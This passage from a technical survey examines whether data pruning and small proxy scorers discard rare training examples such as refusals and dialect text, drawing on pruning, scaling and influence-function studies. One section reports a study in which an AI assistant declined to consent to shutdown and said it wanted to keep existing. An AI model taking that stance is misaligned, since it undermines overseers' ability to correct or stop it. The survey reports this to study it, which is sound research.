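| Forgetting events | 69.4 / 33.3 | 65.2 / 34.0 | 56.1 / 26.3 |
| Class quotas, random within each class | 68.0 / 40.3 | 63.7 / 45.3 | 57.2 / 34.3 |

Keeping 80% of the data with GraNd improved performance on the worst class compared with training on the full dataset. With only 30% kept, GraNd did far worse than random selection on both measures. Favouring hard examples, as GraNd does, is therefore not enough to protect difficult classes when most of the data is pruned.

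### Why class quotas work

Vysogorets and colleagues explain this with a model of two equally common classes, in which each example is a single number. The easy class is centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the hard class on 1 with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier chooses a threshold t and assigns everything above it to the hard class. Its error rates are:

error on easy class = Φ((−1 − t) / 0.5)

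error on hard class = Φ(t − 1)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The average error is lowest at a threshold of about −0.17, where the classifier misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class. The worst-class error is lowest at −0.33, where both error rates are 9.1%. Moving the threshold there raises the average error only from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

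Ordinary training minimises average error, so with classes of equal size it puts the decision threshold near −0.17. Developers can move the threshold to −0.33 by making the ratio of the class sizes match the ratio of their standard deviations, which here means one easy example for every two hard ones. To halve a balanced dataset, they would keep a random third of the easy class and a random two thirds of the hard class.

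Vysogorets and colleagues then replaced random removal with a method that discards the examples closest to the centre of each class. This method removes more of the easy class, whose examples lie closer together, so the class proportions shift in the right direction. But the threshold hardly moves, because its best position depends on the region where the classes overlap, and the method removes nothing there. Random removal shifts the threshold because it also thins out the easy examples in the overlap.

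DRoP, a pruning method for real datasets, sets a quota for each class in proportion to its error rate on held-out images, then picks examples at random within the class. Suppose two classes of equal size have error rates of 10% and 40%, and the developer wants to keep 40% of the data. DRoP keeps 16% of the first class and 64% of the second. If a quota exceeds the size of a class, DRoP keeps the whole class and divides the rest of the quota among the other classes.

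Removing half of CIFAR-100 this way raised worst-class accuracy from 35.8% to 45.3% but lowered average accuracy by 6.3 points. On TinyImageNet, worst-class accuracy rose by only about 2 points and average accuracy fell by about 10.

Vysogorets and colleagues made the scoring model fairer by training it with extra weight on the difficult classes, then pruned by its EL2N scores. The result was among the most biased in the study. They don't establish why, but it may be because EL2N measures error. A scorer that does better on the difficult classes would give their examples lower scores, so pruning would discard more of them.

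### Why some studies find little harm

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, found much milder effects. They used three scores to prune ImageNet to 80% of its images and compared accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes before and after. Accuracy hardly changed for most classes, and it fell slightly more for the classes that had been least accurate before pruning.

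Vysogorets and colleagues report that when Pote and colleagues (2023) pruned by EL2N and kept 80% to 90% of the data, the weakest classes became more accurate than with the full dataset. GraNd's result on CIFAR-100 with 80% of the data kept fits this pattern, but on TinyImageNet GraNd lowered worst-class accuracy from 17.8% to 15.8%.

The share of data kept explains much of the disagreement. In Sorscher and colleagues' experiments, EL2N and random selection both reached around 90% top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the model's five best guesses) with 80% of ImageNet. *Distilling the Knowledge in Data Pruning* reports 62.5% for EL2N and 82.4% for random selection when only 10% is kept.

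Language-model developers often prune heavily. Olmo 3 kept about a third of its deduplicated web documents, and *Superfiltering* and *LESS* tested selections of 5%. The reassuring results came from keeping 80% of the data, so they are little evidence of what happens under heavier pruning.

Sorscher and colleagues found that pruning with every score they tested made the classes more unequal in size, because some classes consisted mostly of low-scoring images and others mostly of high-scoring ones. In their ImageNet experiments, they therefore kept at least half of the images each class would have kept under equal pruning. With 80% kept overall, no class could lose more than 60% of its images. Overall accuracy got worse when they removed this minimum. Their small losses on hard classes are therefore evidence for scoring combined with a quota, not for scoring alone.

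The choice of score also matters. One of the best scores tested was Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score, which gives its highest ranks to atypical examples that a simple noise filter would be likely to remove. Keeping the top 80% of examples by this score gave 90.7% top-5 accuracy, compared with 89.9% for random selection and 90.8% for the full dataset. This is good evidence against a general form of premise 2, since selection can favour unusual examples and still maintain average accuracy. But computing the score takes thousands of training runs, which rules it out for large pools.

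In a theoretical analysis of a simple linear classifier, Sorscher and colleagues found that keeping the hardest examples works best when data is plentiful, while keeping the easiest works better when it is scarce. Tests on CIFAR-10 showed the same switch. A rare kind of example is scarce even in an enormous pool, so a rule that keeps only its hardest cases could leave too few ordinary ones to learn from. The theory covers whole datasets, not rare groups within them, so this extension is a guess, but it would help explain GraNd's collapse at 30%.

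The studies measured different things. Sorscher and colleagues looked at the general pattern across 1,000 classes, in which one badly damaged class would be just one data point. Vysogorets and colleagues reported results for the worst class, a measure that would reveal such damage but can also fluctuate by chance.

Other studies report that removing data can help a disadvantaged group. In *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet*, Zayed et al. added examples with the gender changed to three text classification datasets, then pruned them. Models trained on at most half of the examples were fairer than models trained on all the added data. *Researchers reduce bias in AI models while preserving or improving accuracy* (Zewe) describes an MIT technique that removes the training examples most responsible for a model's failures and improves results for under-represented groups. In both cases, the developers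 chose what to remove with fairness or the failures in mind. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality* (2026) reports that selecting a smaller subset of images reduced dataset bias with little loss of accuracy.

Premise 2 therefore holds only under some conditions. Light pruning often does little harm to weak classes and sometimes helps them. Heavy pruning by score can remove most or all of a class, but a floor or quota can prevent this if the developer knows which classes to protect.

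### What compressed networks forget

Another line of research seems to connect this loss to small models. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned networks instead of data, setting a growing share of their parameters to zero during training. They compared 30 networks trained at each level of compression with 30 uncompressed ones.

Removing 90% of the networks' parameters lowered average accuracy on ImageNet from 76.7% to 72.6%, but accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. The compressed networks' most common answer differed from the uncompressed networks' on 10.3% of test images. *Prune Responsibly* (2020), a study of more than 100,000 image models, also found uneven losses across classes.

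Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images, without telling them which ones compression had affected. About 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, so some of the changed answers were probably harmless. But 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. Compression thus affected both noisy examples and the image equivalent of edge cases.

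This is only indirect evidence about small proxy models. A compressed network starts out large and loses parameters as it trains, while a proxy is usually small from the start, so the two may learn different things. In a more direct comparison, Vysogorets and colleagues trained networks on all of CIFAR-100, and one with 125 million parameters beat one with 20 million by 4 points on average and by almost 10 points on the worst class. The two networks also had different designs, so size may not account for the whole gap.

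A bigger obstacle is that a small model's errors on a rare dialect could make a filter discard more examples of that dialect or keep more of them, depending on the selection score. Hooker and colleagues measured the networks' answers but did not use the networks to select data.

### From image classes to language

Image datasets come with a list of classes, so researchers can count what a filter removed from each class and set quotas. A pool of text has no such list for kinds of refusal or dialect. Even a quota for "refusals" would not protect a rare type of refusal, such as one that declines a dangerous medical request but directs the person to urgent help.

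The classes in these experiments are also not very rare. Each class makes up 1% of CIFAR-100. Vysogorets and colleagues created an unbalanced version of TinyImageNet, on which DRoP beat EL2N in both average and worst-class accuracy, but the largest class was at most 20 times the size of the smallest. A type of refusal could easily be thousands of times rarer than ordinary requests.

Image networks also train on each example far more often than language models do. The CIFAR networks in *DROP* trained for 160 passes through the data, while Olmo 3's training repeated even its best web documents at most seven times. An image used 160 times may affect a network much more than a web page used once affects a language model, so the image results could overstate the loss from filtering out one page. But if a language model needs many examples to learn a behaviour, removing half of a small group could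 do more damage than it would in an image dataset.

Success is also harder to define for a language model than for an image classifier, whose labels are either right or wrong. A language model can correctly decline a request and still give poor advice, or there may be several safe ways to answer. Its refusal rate could stay the same while its refusals became less useful.

Noise is also harder to identify in language data than in images. Most people would agree that labelling a horse as a donkey is a mistake. But if one annotator in ten thinks a model should decline a certain request, a filter for labelling errors may remove that annotator's judgements, even though they reflect a real minority view.

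## Do small and large models value the same examples?

Premise 3 is that a small scorer removes more of the rare kinds of data than a large one does. This can only be true if the two score examples differently.

Much of the research on this question compares how small and large models respond to whole datasets. This evidence only partly answers a question about individual documents, because the same dataset out of ten can be the best one for training both models even if different documents in it are useful to each.

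### Ten training sets and six tests

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) make the best case for small proxies in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten training sets. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia or books, and data selection methods produced the other four. They measured every model's loss on six test sets to see whether the training sets that worked best for small models also worked best for the largest.

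Small and large models mostly valued the same examples. The losses of 57-million-parameter models rose and fell closely with those of the 760-million-parameter models, despite using 175 times less training compute. The smallest models, with 40 million parameters and 370 times less compute, tracked the largest well on four of the six tests, but less closely on SQuAD, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

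On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible ending to a description, some proxies did no better than guessing, but their losses still tracked those of the large models. This can happen because loss can improve when accuracy does not. If better data raises the probability of the right ending from 0.20 to 0.24 while a wrong ending stays at 0.30, the loss falls but the model still picks the wrong ending. By the same reasoning, a small model that mishandles every borderline medical question might still show which training data would help a large one.

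Agreement varied more across individual test questions. For each question, Khaddaj and colleagues calculated the share of the variation in the large model's loss across training sets that the small model's loss could account for. This share was high for the great majority of HellaSwag questions but lower for many in SQuAD. Two models can therefore agree on a test overall while differing on some of its questions.

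Two features of the experiment made agreement between small and large models easier. The training sets were very different, and it is unsurprising that models of both sizes answer questions about Wikipedia better after training on Wikipedia than after training on computer code. Two versions of a web dataset that differ only by 300 refusals would be almost identical by comparison. The models were also close in size. The 760-million-parameter models were only 13 times as large as the 57-million-parameter ones, and much of the difference in compute came from training the small models on less text. The Olmo 3 team, by contrast, used 30-million-parameter models to choose a data mixture for models of up to 32 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as large.

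### From datasets to documents

Engstrom and colleagues used small models for the harder job of picking individual pieces of text. Four proxies with 125 million parameters scored about 217 million slices of C4, a cleaned web crawl, by each slice's predicted effect on three target tasks. On average over 15 benchmarks, models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the selected text did as well as a larger model trained on random text with twice the compute. The proxies did much worse on the benchmarks than the models they selected text for.

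The gains were uneven. Accuracy on NewsQA, a reading test, rose from 7.5% to 15.6%, while accuracy on HellaSwag fell from 44.9% to 42.3%. When the team targeted only LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the models did worse on world knowledge than models trained on random text. Those losses probably reflect the choice of target tasks more than the size of the proxy. The experiment shows that a small scorer is useful, but no 1.3-billion-parameter model scored the pool, so it doesn't show whether a large scorer would have picked the same text.

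Khaddaj and colleagues used the same selection method with proxies of 125, 350 and 760 million parameters. Each proxy scored a pool of 80 million pieces of text, and each selection was used to train a new 760-million-parameter model. Every selection beat random text. The benefit persisted with proxies that used up to about 4 times less compute than the target, but shrank with smaller ones. Small models could predict the effect of whole datasets with 175 times less compute, so picking documents seems to be harder, though the two results are not strictly comparable because one is a correlation and the other a benchmark score.

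A small model's scores can match a large model's closely on average over a large dataset but be much less accurate for a small group of documents. Suppose the small model's score for each document equals the large model's score plus an independent random error. Averaging over a million documents shrinks the error by a factor of 1,000, the square root of a million. Averaging over 300 refusals shrinks it by a factor of only about 17, and the score for a single document keeps its full error. If the small model makes the same mistake about every refusal, averaging does not reduce that error at all.

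Size had even less effect in their experiments with image classifiers. They used scores from networks of different sizes to predict how the largest network's loss would change with its training data, then measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. On ImageNet, the correlation was 0.21 with the largest network's own scores and 0.19 with scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller. But 0.21 is low, partly because training is random and partly because current methods estimate influence poorly. Scores this noisy could easily hide a real difference between small and large networks.

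### When the learning rate reverses a ranking

Some of the disagreement between small and large models comes from the learning rate (the size of a training step, η in the earlier formulas) rather than from model size. Wang and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter GPT-2 models on DCLM, a filtered web dataset, and on a version of it with stricter removal of repeated text. They used two similar, typical learning rates. The original dataset gave better results at the lower rate, and the stricter version gave better results at the slightly higher rate.

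They explain the reversal with an approximation for a single training step:

change in validation loss ≈ −η × (g_val · g) + (η² / 2) × (g · Hg)

Here g is the gradient on the training data and g_val is the gradient on the validation data, which is text held back for testing. The first term is the gradient alignment that *LESS* uses to score examples. H, the Hessian, describes how the slope of the validation loss changes as the parameters move, so the second term measures how sharply that loss curves along the step. If it curves sharply, a step in a good direction can overshoot.

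Because the second term grows with the square of η, it matters little at small learning rates and a lot at larger ones. Take two datasets with invented values. Dataset A has an alignment of 1.0 and a curvature of 10, and dataset B has 0.8 and 2. The formula gives these changes in loss:

| Dataset | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.0095 | −0.05 |
| B | −0.0079 | −0.07 |

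Dataset A is better at the low learning rate and dataset B at the high one, with the ranking reversing at 0.05. A developer who runs every trial at one fixed rate may therefore pick a dataset that suits that rate. The team training the target model will usually tune the learning rate to the chosen dataset, so the trial should have compared the datasets with each at its own best rate.

Wang and colleagues propose training the proxies at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 data recipes that differed in source mixture, filtering and deduplication, and they tuned the target models separately for each recipe. At standard rates, the rank correlation between the proxies' ordering of the recipes and a larger GPT-2 model's ordering was below 0.75. At rates below 0.0001, it was above 0.92 for all three proxies. With a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 as the proxy and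 a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model as the target, the correlation rose above 0.95.

They also prove a version of this result for random-feature models, which are simplified networks in which training adjusts only the last layer. If such a model is wide enough and the learning rate is low enough, it will very probably rank two datasets the same way as an infinitely wide model would. The proof does not cover real language models, but it supports the idea that a low learning rate lets the true difference between datasets outweigh the randomness of training.

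The improvement matters for rare kinds of text because the results in parts of the test data were much worse than the overall correlation suggested. At standard learning rates, the correlation was near zero or negative for many individual domains and benchmarks, which made the proxy's ranking useless or backwards for those. Lower rates improved the correlation for nearly all of them. But these domains are broad categories of text, much larger than any single type of refusal.

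Better transfer would not necessarily protect rare examples. At a very low learning rate, the ranking depends almost entirely on how well the training data aligns with the average validation text, so refusals have little effect on it if the validation text contains few of them. Six of the 23 recipes varied how much high-perplexity web text they included. A good proxy can show whether that web text lowers the average loss, but not whether the dialect posts in it are worth keeping.

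### Mixtures that suit one size

In *Adaptive Data Optimization*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue against relying on small proxies at all. Their method adjusts the mixture of data sources while the target model trains, using forecasts of how fast its loss on each source will fall. They found that predictions of a large model's loss varied widely when extrapolated from only a few small models, and varied even more for individual sources. They also point out that mixtures chosen with a proxy depend on the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

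Their results include a clear case where a small trial was a poor guide to how two data mixtures would compare in a larger model. One mixture gave equal weight to each of the 22 text sources in the Pile. The other used weights from DoReMi, an earlier method that relies on a proxy model. In models with 124 million parameters, the two were nearly tied across seven benchmarks, at 45.7% for equal weights and 45.5% for DoReMi. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, equal weights scored 55.7% and DoReMi 57.5%.

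Size may not be the main cause here, because the small models also trained on less data, about 15 billion tokens compared with about 125 billion for the large ones. Equal weights give a small source far more than its natural share, so a long training run repeats it many times. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the short run avoided most of this repetition. A short trial could therefore understate the harm that extra weight for a rare kind of text would do in the full run. This error favours rare data, the opposite of what we would expect from premise 3.

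The mixtures their own method learned also differed between the two model sizes. The share of code in the small model's mixture started high and then declined. In the large model's mixture, it fell quickly at first and rose again towards the end of training. A source's usefulness therefore seems to depend on both the model and the stage of training, but a filter usually scores each document only once.

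### Proxies from another family

Developers often use a proxy from a different model family, with a different design and training data. In *SPICE*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of family and size. Their method selects fine-tuning examples that add new information and penalises those whose gradients conflict with the gradients of examples already chosen. They used three proxies to each select 10% of a pool of 97,500 examples, then fine-tuned five target models on the selected examples. The table gives average scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

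| Target model | Qwen2-0.5B as proxy | Qwen2-7B as proxy | LLaMA2-7B as proxy | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 31.1 | 30.8 | 29.9 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.1 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2-72B | 77.9 | 78.0 | 77.4 | 77.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 23.6 | 23.4 | 24.1 | 23.6 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 51.4 | 51.4 | 50.9 | 51.1 |

Within the Qwen2 family, the size of the proxy made almost no difference. A proxy with half a billion parameters did about as well as one with 7 billion, even when it selected data for a model 144 times its size. Qwen2 models scored 0.6 to 1.2 points lower when the proxy came from another family, which Chang and colleagues describe as limited transfer between architectures. But LLaMA2-70B did slightly better with data selected by the Qwen2 proxies than with data selected by a smaller model from its own family. All these gaps are small, and some may be noise.

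Two selections can produce similar benchmark scores even if they share few examples. Chang and colleagues also compared their selection with the one that *LESS* made from the same pool. The two shared only 1% to 2% of their examples, less than the roughly 10% expected by chance. LLaMA2-7B averaged 31.1 on eight benchmarks with their selection and 30.2 with the one from *LESS*. A small proxy could therefore match a large one on benchmarks while selecting quite different refusals.

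### Shared words and shared themes

The clearest sign that size changes what a model draws on comes from an older study of individual texts, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023). The study searched for the training texts that contributed most to answers an AI assistant had given. An influence function estimates how much more likely an answer would become if developers added one more copy of a text to the training data. The study used four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, and searched at least 10 million text sequences in most experiments.

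In one of the answers, the assistant declined to consent to being shut down and said it wanted to continue existing. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of words with this exchange but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about bishops in colonial America and included the word "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top texts shared few words with the exchange but had a related theme. In one, a spaceship's computer talks with a crew that is about to leave it behind, and in another, a man is close to dying of thirst in a desert.

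A second answer rejected a proposal to trade some harmlessness for more helpfulness, calling it a "race to the bottom". The smallest model's top text used the same phrase in a discussion of parody, while the largest model's top text was about designing goals for AI systems so that the systems avoid causing damage. Size mattered much less for a factual query about how economists measure inflation, where the top texts for both models mentioned the consumer price index.

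The team also translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English texts that had most influenced the original exchange had almost no influence on the translations, but their influence grew with model size. A small model may be similarly poor at connecting a dialect text with a standard English text with the same meaning. The effect would probably be weaker, because a dialect shares many more words with standard English than Korean does.

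These findings suggest how a small proxy could go wrong with refusals. Suppose the reference set includes a refusal to help someone make a poison. Scores from a small model might be highest for training examples that contain the same apology, while scores from a large one might also be high for a toxicologist's account of why she withheld a method from publication. Selecting data with the small model would then keep the stock refusals and drop some of the text that explains the reasons for them. This is a guess, since Grosse and colleagues did not use the scores to select data.

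The evidence has other limits. The study covered a modest number of queries, and any single text had only a small effect on the answer. The models were pretrained but not fine-tuned, so the results show which texts made an answer possible, not why the finished assistant gave it. The method also relies on approximations that may miss large changes in how a network works.

Grosse and colleagues' results do not contradict those of Khaddaj and colleagues, whose largest language model was smaller than the smallest one Grosse and colleagues tested. Models with 57 million and 760 million parameters may value the same examples because both rely largely on shared words, and this may change only at larger sizes. Khaddaj and colleagues also tested mostly general text, reading and factual questions, where Grosse and colleagues' inflation example suggests that size matters less. The closest evidence so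 far on safety-related behaviour points to a real difference between small and large models, but it comes from a few examples.

### What a high rank correlation can hide

Even a direct comparison of scores could miss the loss of a rare kind of example. Suppose two scorers rank a pool of 100,000 examples in the same order, except for 300 refusals. The large scorer spreads the refusals evenly through the top tenth, and the small scorer puts them in the last 300 places. Spearman's rank correlation is:

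ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (N × (N² − 1))

N is the number of examples, and d is the difference between an example's two ranks. The average refusal falls from about rank 5,000 to about rank 99,850, so d is about 94,850 and d² is about 9 billion. The 300 refusals together add about 2.7 trillion to the sum of d². The other examples each move up by at most 300 places and together add less than 0.01 trillion. Multiplying the sum by 6 and dividing by N³, or 10^15, gives about 0.016. Subtracting this from 1 gives the rank correlation, which is still about 0.98.

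Measuring the overlap between the selected examples would hide the problem almost as well. If each scorer keeps its top tenth, the two selections share 9,700 of their 10,000 examples, even though the large scorer keeps every refusal and the small scorer keeps none.

The rarer the examples, the less they affect the rank correlation between two models' scores. If 10 refusals in a pool of 100,000 examples fall from the top tenth of the ranking to the bottom, the correlation stays at about 0.9995. Khaddaj and colleagues calculated rank correlations between the scores that proxies of different sizes gave to the same 80 million pieces of text. In that pool, 8,000 refusals could fall this far and lower the correlation by only about 0.0005. At a correlation of 0.80, the highest that Li and colleagues found between GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B, about 3,700 of every 100,000 examples could do so.

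Real disagreements are unlikely to be confined to one kind of example, but the correlation measures only how much two rankings differ, not which examples moved or in which direction. It would be the same if the disagreement were spread over thousands of unrelated web pages, or if the small scorer had moved the 300 refusals from the bottom to the top. Even a proxy designed to preserve the target's influence scores could pass a correlation test and still score refusals wrongly.

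The first half of premise 3 is therefore true in a weak sense. Scores change with model size, but small and large models agree well on average, and some of the disagreement comes from learning rates, training length or model family. None of these studies reported how models of different sizes rank refusals, borderline requests or dialect within a pool of training data, so the high average agreement does not show that a small proxy would rank these examples as a large model would.

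## Why a filter tuned on a small model can be too strict for a large one

Two models can rank a pool of data in the same order and still learn best from different amounts of it. Developers can choose the cut-off with a recipe trial, in which they compare small models trained on, say, the top 3%, 10% and 30% of the data. The share that suits a small model may be too small for the target, so premise 3 could hold even if a small scorer ranked every refusal exactly as a large one would.

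### One ranking and two cut-offs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found this difference in preference training. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one. To measure the difficulty of a pair, they trained a model on half of the data and computed its loss on pairs from the other half:

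validation loss = −log σ(β × (rise in log-probability of better answer − rise in log-probability of worse answer))

"Rise" means the change since the start of preference training, β is a small constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 if training on other pairs has favoured neither answer, lower if it has favoured the answer the annotators preferred, and higher if it has favoured the other one. Gao and colleagues repeated this with three random splits and averaged the losses.

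They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on growing shares of about 7,000 preference pairs, starting with the easiest. They measured how often a reward model (a model trained to score answers) scored each trained model's answers above GPT-4 Turbo's. Over ten runs per size, this win rate was highest when the 3B model was trained on the easiest 64% of the pairs, the 7B model on 71% and the 14B model on 81%. Largely the same pairs were easy for all three sizes, so the main difference was how many of the harder pairs each could benefit from.

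Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs that the 3B and 14B models rank in the same order of difficulty, and 100 of them concern borderline medical requests. Of those 100, 20 are among the easiest 6,400 pairs, 60 are among the next 1,700, and 20 are among the hardest 1,900.

| Cut-off | All pairs kept | Borderline medical pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the 3B model (64%) | 6,400 | 20 |
| Best for the 14B model (81%) | 8,100 | 80 |

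With the 3B model's cut-off, the 14B model loses 21% of all the pairs it could have used, but 75% of the borderline medical ones. The 75% figure depends on where the medical pairs fall in the ranking, and those positions are invented. If the medical pairs were spread evenly through the ranking, the model would lose 21% of them too. If they were all among the hardest 1,900, both cut-offs would remove all of them.

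Gao and colleagues provide a little evidence about pairs near the cut-off. They show three from around the 60% mark, as ranked with a 7B Mistral model. All three have correct labels, but they call for arithmetic with large numbers, careful logic, and a translation from Japanese into Filipino. The three hardest pairs look much more like noise. In two of them, the answer that annotators marked as better is padded with chatter. Pairs on which people disagree might also score as hard, but Gao and colleagues did not check this.

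One experiment used a 3B model to order pairs by difficulty, then trained a 7B model on them. The 7B model improved, but slightly less than with its own ordering. The experiment changed the order of the pairs and not the cut-off, so it doesn't measure how much an overly strict filter harms the larger model.

### Limited capacity

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, use a simple mathematical model to explain why a large model can absorb data that harms a small one. The learner faces several tasks, each linking one kind of input to one pattern of output, and has room for only r patterns. The lowest error it can reach is:

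lowest error = unavoidable noise + s(r+1) + s(r+2) + …

Here s(1), s(2) and so on are the sizes of the separate patterns in the data, from largest to smallest. In the simplest case, where the tasks are equally strong and their outputs have nothing in common, each pattern's size is its task's share of the data. The learner then does best by learning the most common tasks and leaving out the rarest.

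In a hypothetical pool, 60% of the examples are spam, 39.9% are ordinary questions and answers, and 0.1% are borderline requests. A strict filter removes the spam and the borderline requests. A small model with room for one task learns only spam from the full pool and only ordinary answers from the filtered pool, so the filter helps it a lot. A large model with room for three tasks learns all three from the full pool, so the filter only prevents it from learning the borderline requests. A trial with the small model would favor the strict filter, which would be the right choice for that model.

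The example shows the direction of the effect but not its size, because language models do not have a fixed number of slots. Restoring the borderline requests lowers the large model's average error by only 0.001, so the average would again hardly show that they were missing.

### Limited training time

Large models also need time to benefit from difficult data. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) fine-tuned five Qwen models on two larger models' answers to maths questions. For each question, they selected either the answer to which the model being trained assigned the highest probability or the one to which it assigned the lowest. They compared the two resulting versions of each model on ten tests, mostly in mathematics. The table gives the number of tests on which the version trained on improbable answers scored higher.

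| Size of trained model | After one pass through the data | After five passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 | 0 |
| 3B | 0 | 0 |
| 4B | 0 | 3 |
| 7B | 0 | 6 |
| 8B | 1 | 9 |

They explain the pattern with a proof about simple linear classifiers, in which a student learns from a teacher's labels:

final student = starting student + the part of (teacher − starting student) that the data reveal and the student can represent

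The student learns probable answers quickly because they are close to what it already produces, but they contain little that is new to it. Improbable answers contain more new information, much of which a small student can't represent. A larger student can represent it but takes longer to learn it.

The models differ in more than size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The 7B model was a specialist maths model, and the 4B and 8B models came from a newer generation than the others. Dang and colleagues also report the best of up to 20 saved versions of each model, and some of the gaps are tiny. On AIME, which has 30 questions, the 8B model's lead with improbable answers is one question.

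If the pattern is real, recipe trials make easy data look better for the target model than it is, both because the trial models are small and because they are trained only briefly. When a harmful request has several acceptable replies, such a trial might favour a stock refusal over a more informative one because the small model assigns the stock refusal a higher probability. None of these studies tested this.

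### How much web text to keep

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on cut-offs. Its method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), scores web documents by their similarity to questions from standard benchmarks. Mizrahi and colleagues kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or all of Nemotron-CC, a large collection of cleaned and partly rewritten web text. They trained 53 models, with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters, on each version.

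Keeping 3% gave the best average accuracy at small computing budgets, but lighter filters overtook it as the budget grew. The team summarised the trend in a formula, where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

best share to keep (%) = 0.00004 × C^0.25

Ten times as much computing power therefore raises the best share by a factor of about 1.8. On a second collection, DCLM-RefinedWeb, the exponent was only 0.14. The two formulas give these shares:

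| Training operations | Nemotron-CC | DCLM-RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 4% | 4% |
| 10^21 | 7% | 5% |
| 10^22 | 13% | 7% |
| 10^23 | 22% | 10% |

The largest models behind these formulas were trained with about 6 × 10^21 operations, so the last two rows are extrapolations. The formulas also assume that developers make the model larger as they add training data. When Mizrahi and colleagues fixed the size at 6.6 billion parameters and only trained for longer, the best share still rose from 3% to 10%, but they predicted it would not reach 30% at any budget below 10^24 operations. This slower trend may be the relevant one for the many developers who train fairly small models for a very long time.

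The size of the scorer, by contrast, made little difference. The team replaced its fastText classifier with a 302-million-parameter language model, which more accurately predicted whether a document belonged in the top tenth (82% correct, compared with 75%). But the 7-billion-parameter models trained on the documents it selected averaged 61.6% on the benchmarks, compared with 62.2% for those trained on fastText's selection. A developer who uses a larger scorer but keeps a cut-off tuned on small models may therefore gain nothing.

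### When the good data run out

A short trial also does not show the harm from repeating data, as in Jiang and colleagues' comparison of data mixtures. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC contains about 630 billion tokens. A proxy trained on 10 billion tokens would not repeat any documents, but a target trained on 15 trillion would need about 24 passes over the selection.

Mohri and colleagues studied this at a reduced scale by applying five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the sample and the loosest kept about half. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the data as needed, and measured the loss on three collections of cleaner text.

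For models with 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions still outperformed the unfiltered sample after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes through the sample. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually outperformed all five. Even adding documents with their words in random order lowered the loss of a 330-million-parameter model, probably because such documents still show which words occur together.

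Developers still have reason to filter now, because the larger the pool, the longer a model must train before using the unfiltered pool gives better results. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, three through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extend the trend to a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens and estimate that training on everything would overtake RefinedWeb, a set of mostly rule-based filters, at around 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far.

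Developers can also respond to a shortage by repeating strictly filtered data. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared ten passes through the top tenth of RefinedWeb with one pass through the whole of it. The ten passes gave better results at several computing budgets, as long as training used a higher weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and limits overfitting. For a 12.6-billion-parameter model, doubling weight decay raised the score after ten passes from 0.489 to 0.523, compared with 0.550 for one pass through fresh text of the same quality. With too few distinct documents, however, repetition gave worse results than the larger dataset.

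A shortage of data therefore doesn't force developers to loosen the filter, at least if they only want high average performance. But repeating the selected data can't restore a kind of text that the filter removed, such as posts in a certain dialect.

### The case for strict filters

A strict filter can be right for the model it was tuned on. Gao and colleagues used their findings to develop Selective DPO, a method that trains only on the easiest pairs. They kept half of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. Part of that gain comes from longer answers, which judges tend to prefer. After correcting for length, the gains were 12 points for Mistral-7B and 6.7 for Llama-3-8B.

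Mislabelled data does not seem to explain most of the benefit. In a separate experiment on the smaller dataset, the team swapped the better and worse answers in the hardest 40% of pairs. The swap should have helped if most of those labels had been wrong, but performance still fell when training reached those pairs.

Selective DPO improved the win rate but lowered Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 30.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.5%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the removal of hard examples, many of which involve mathematics, and partly to correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6%, so a small change in the cut-off can remove or restore a particular skill.

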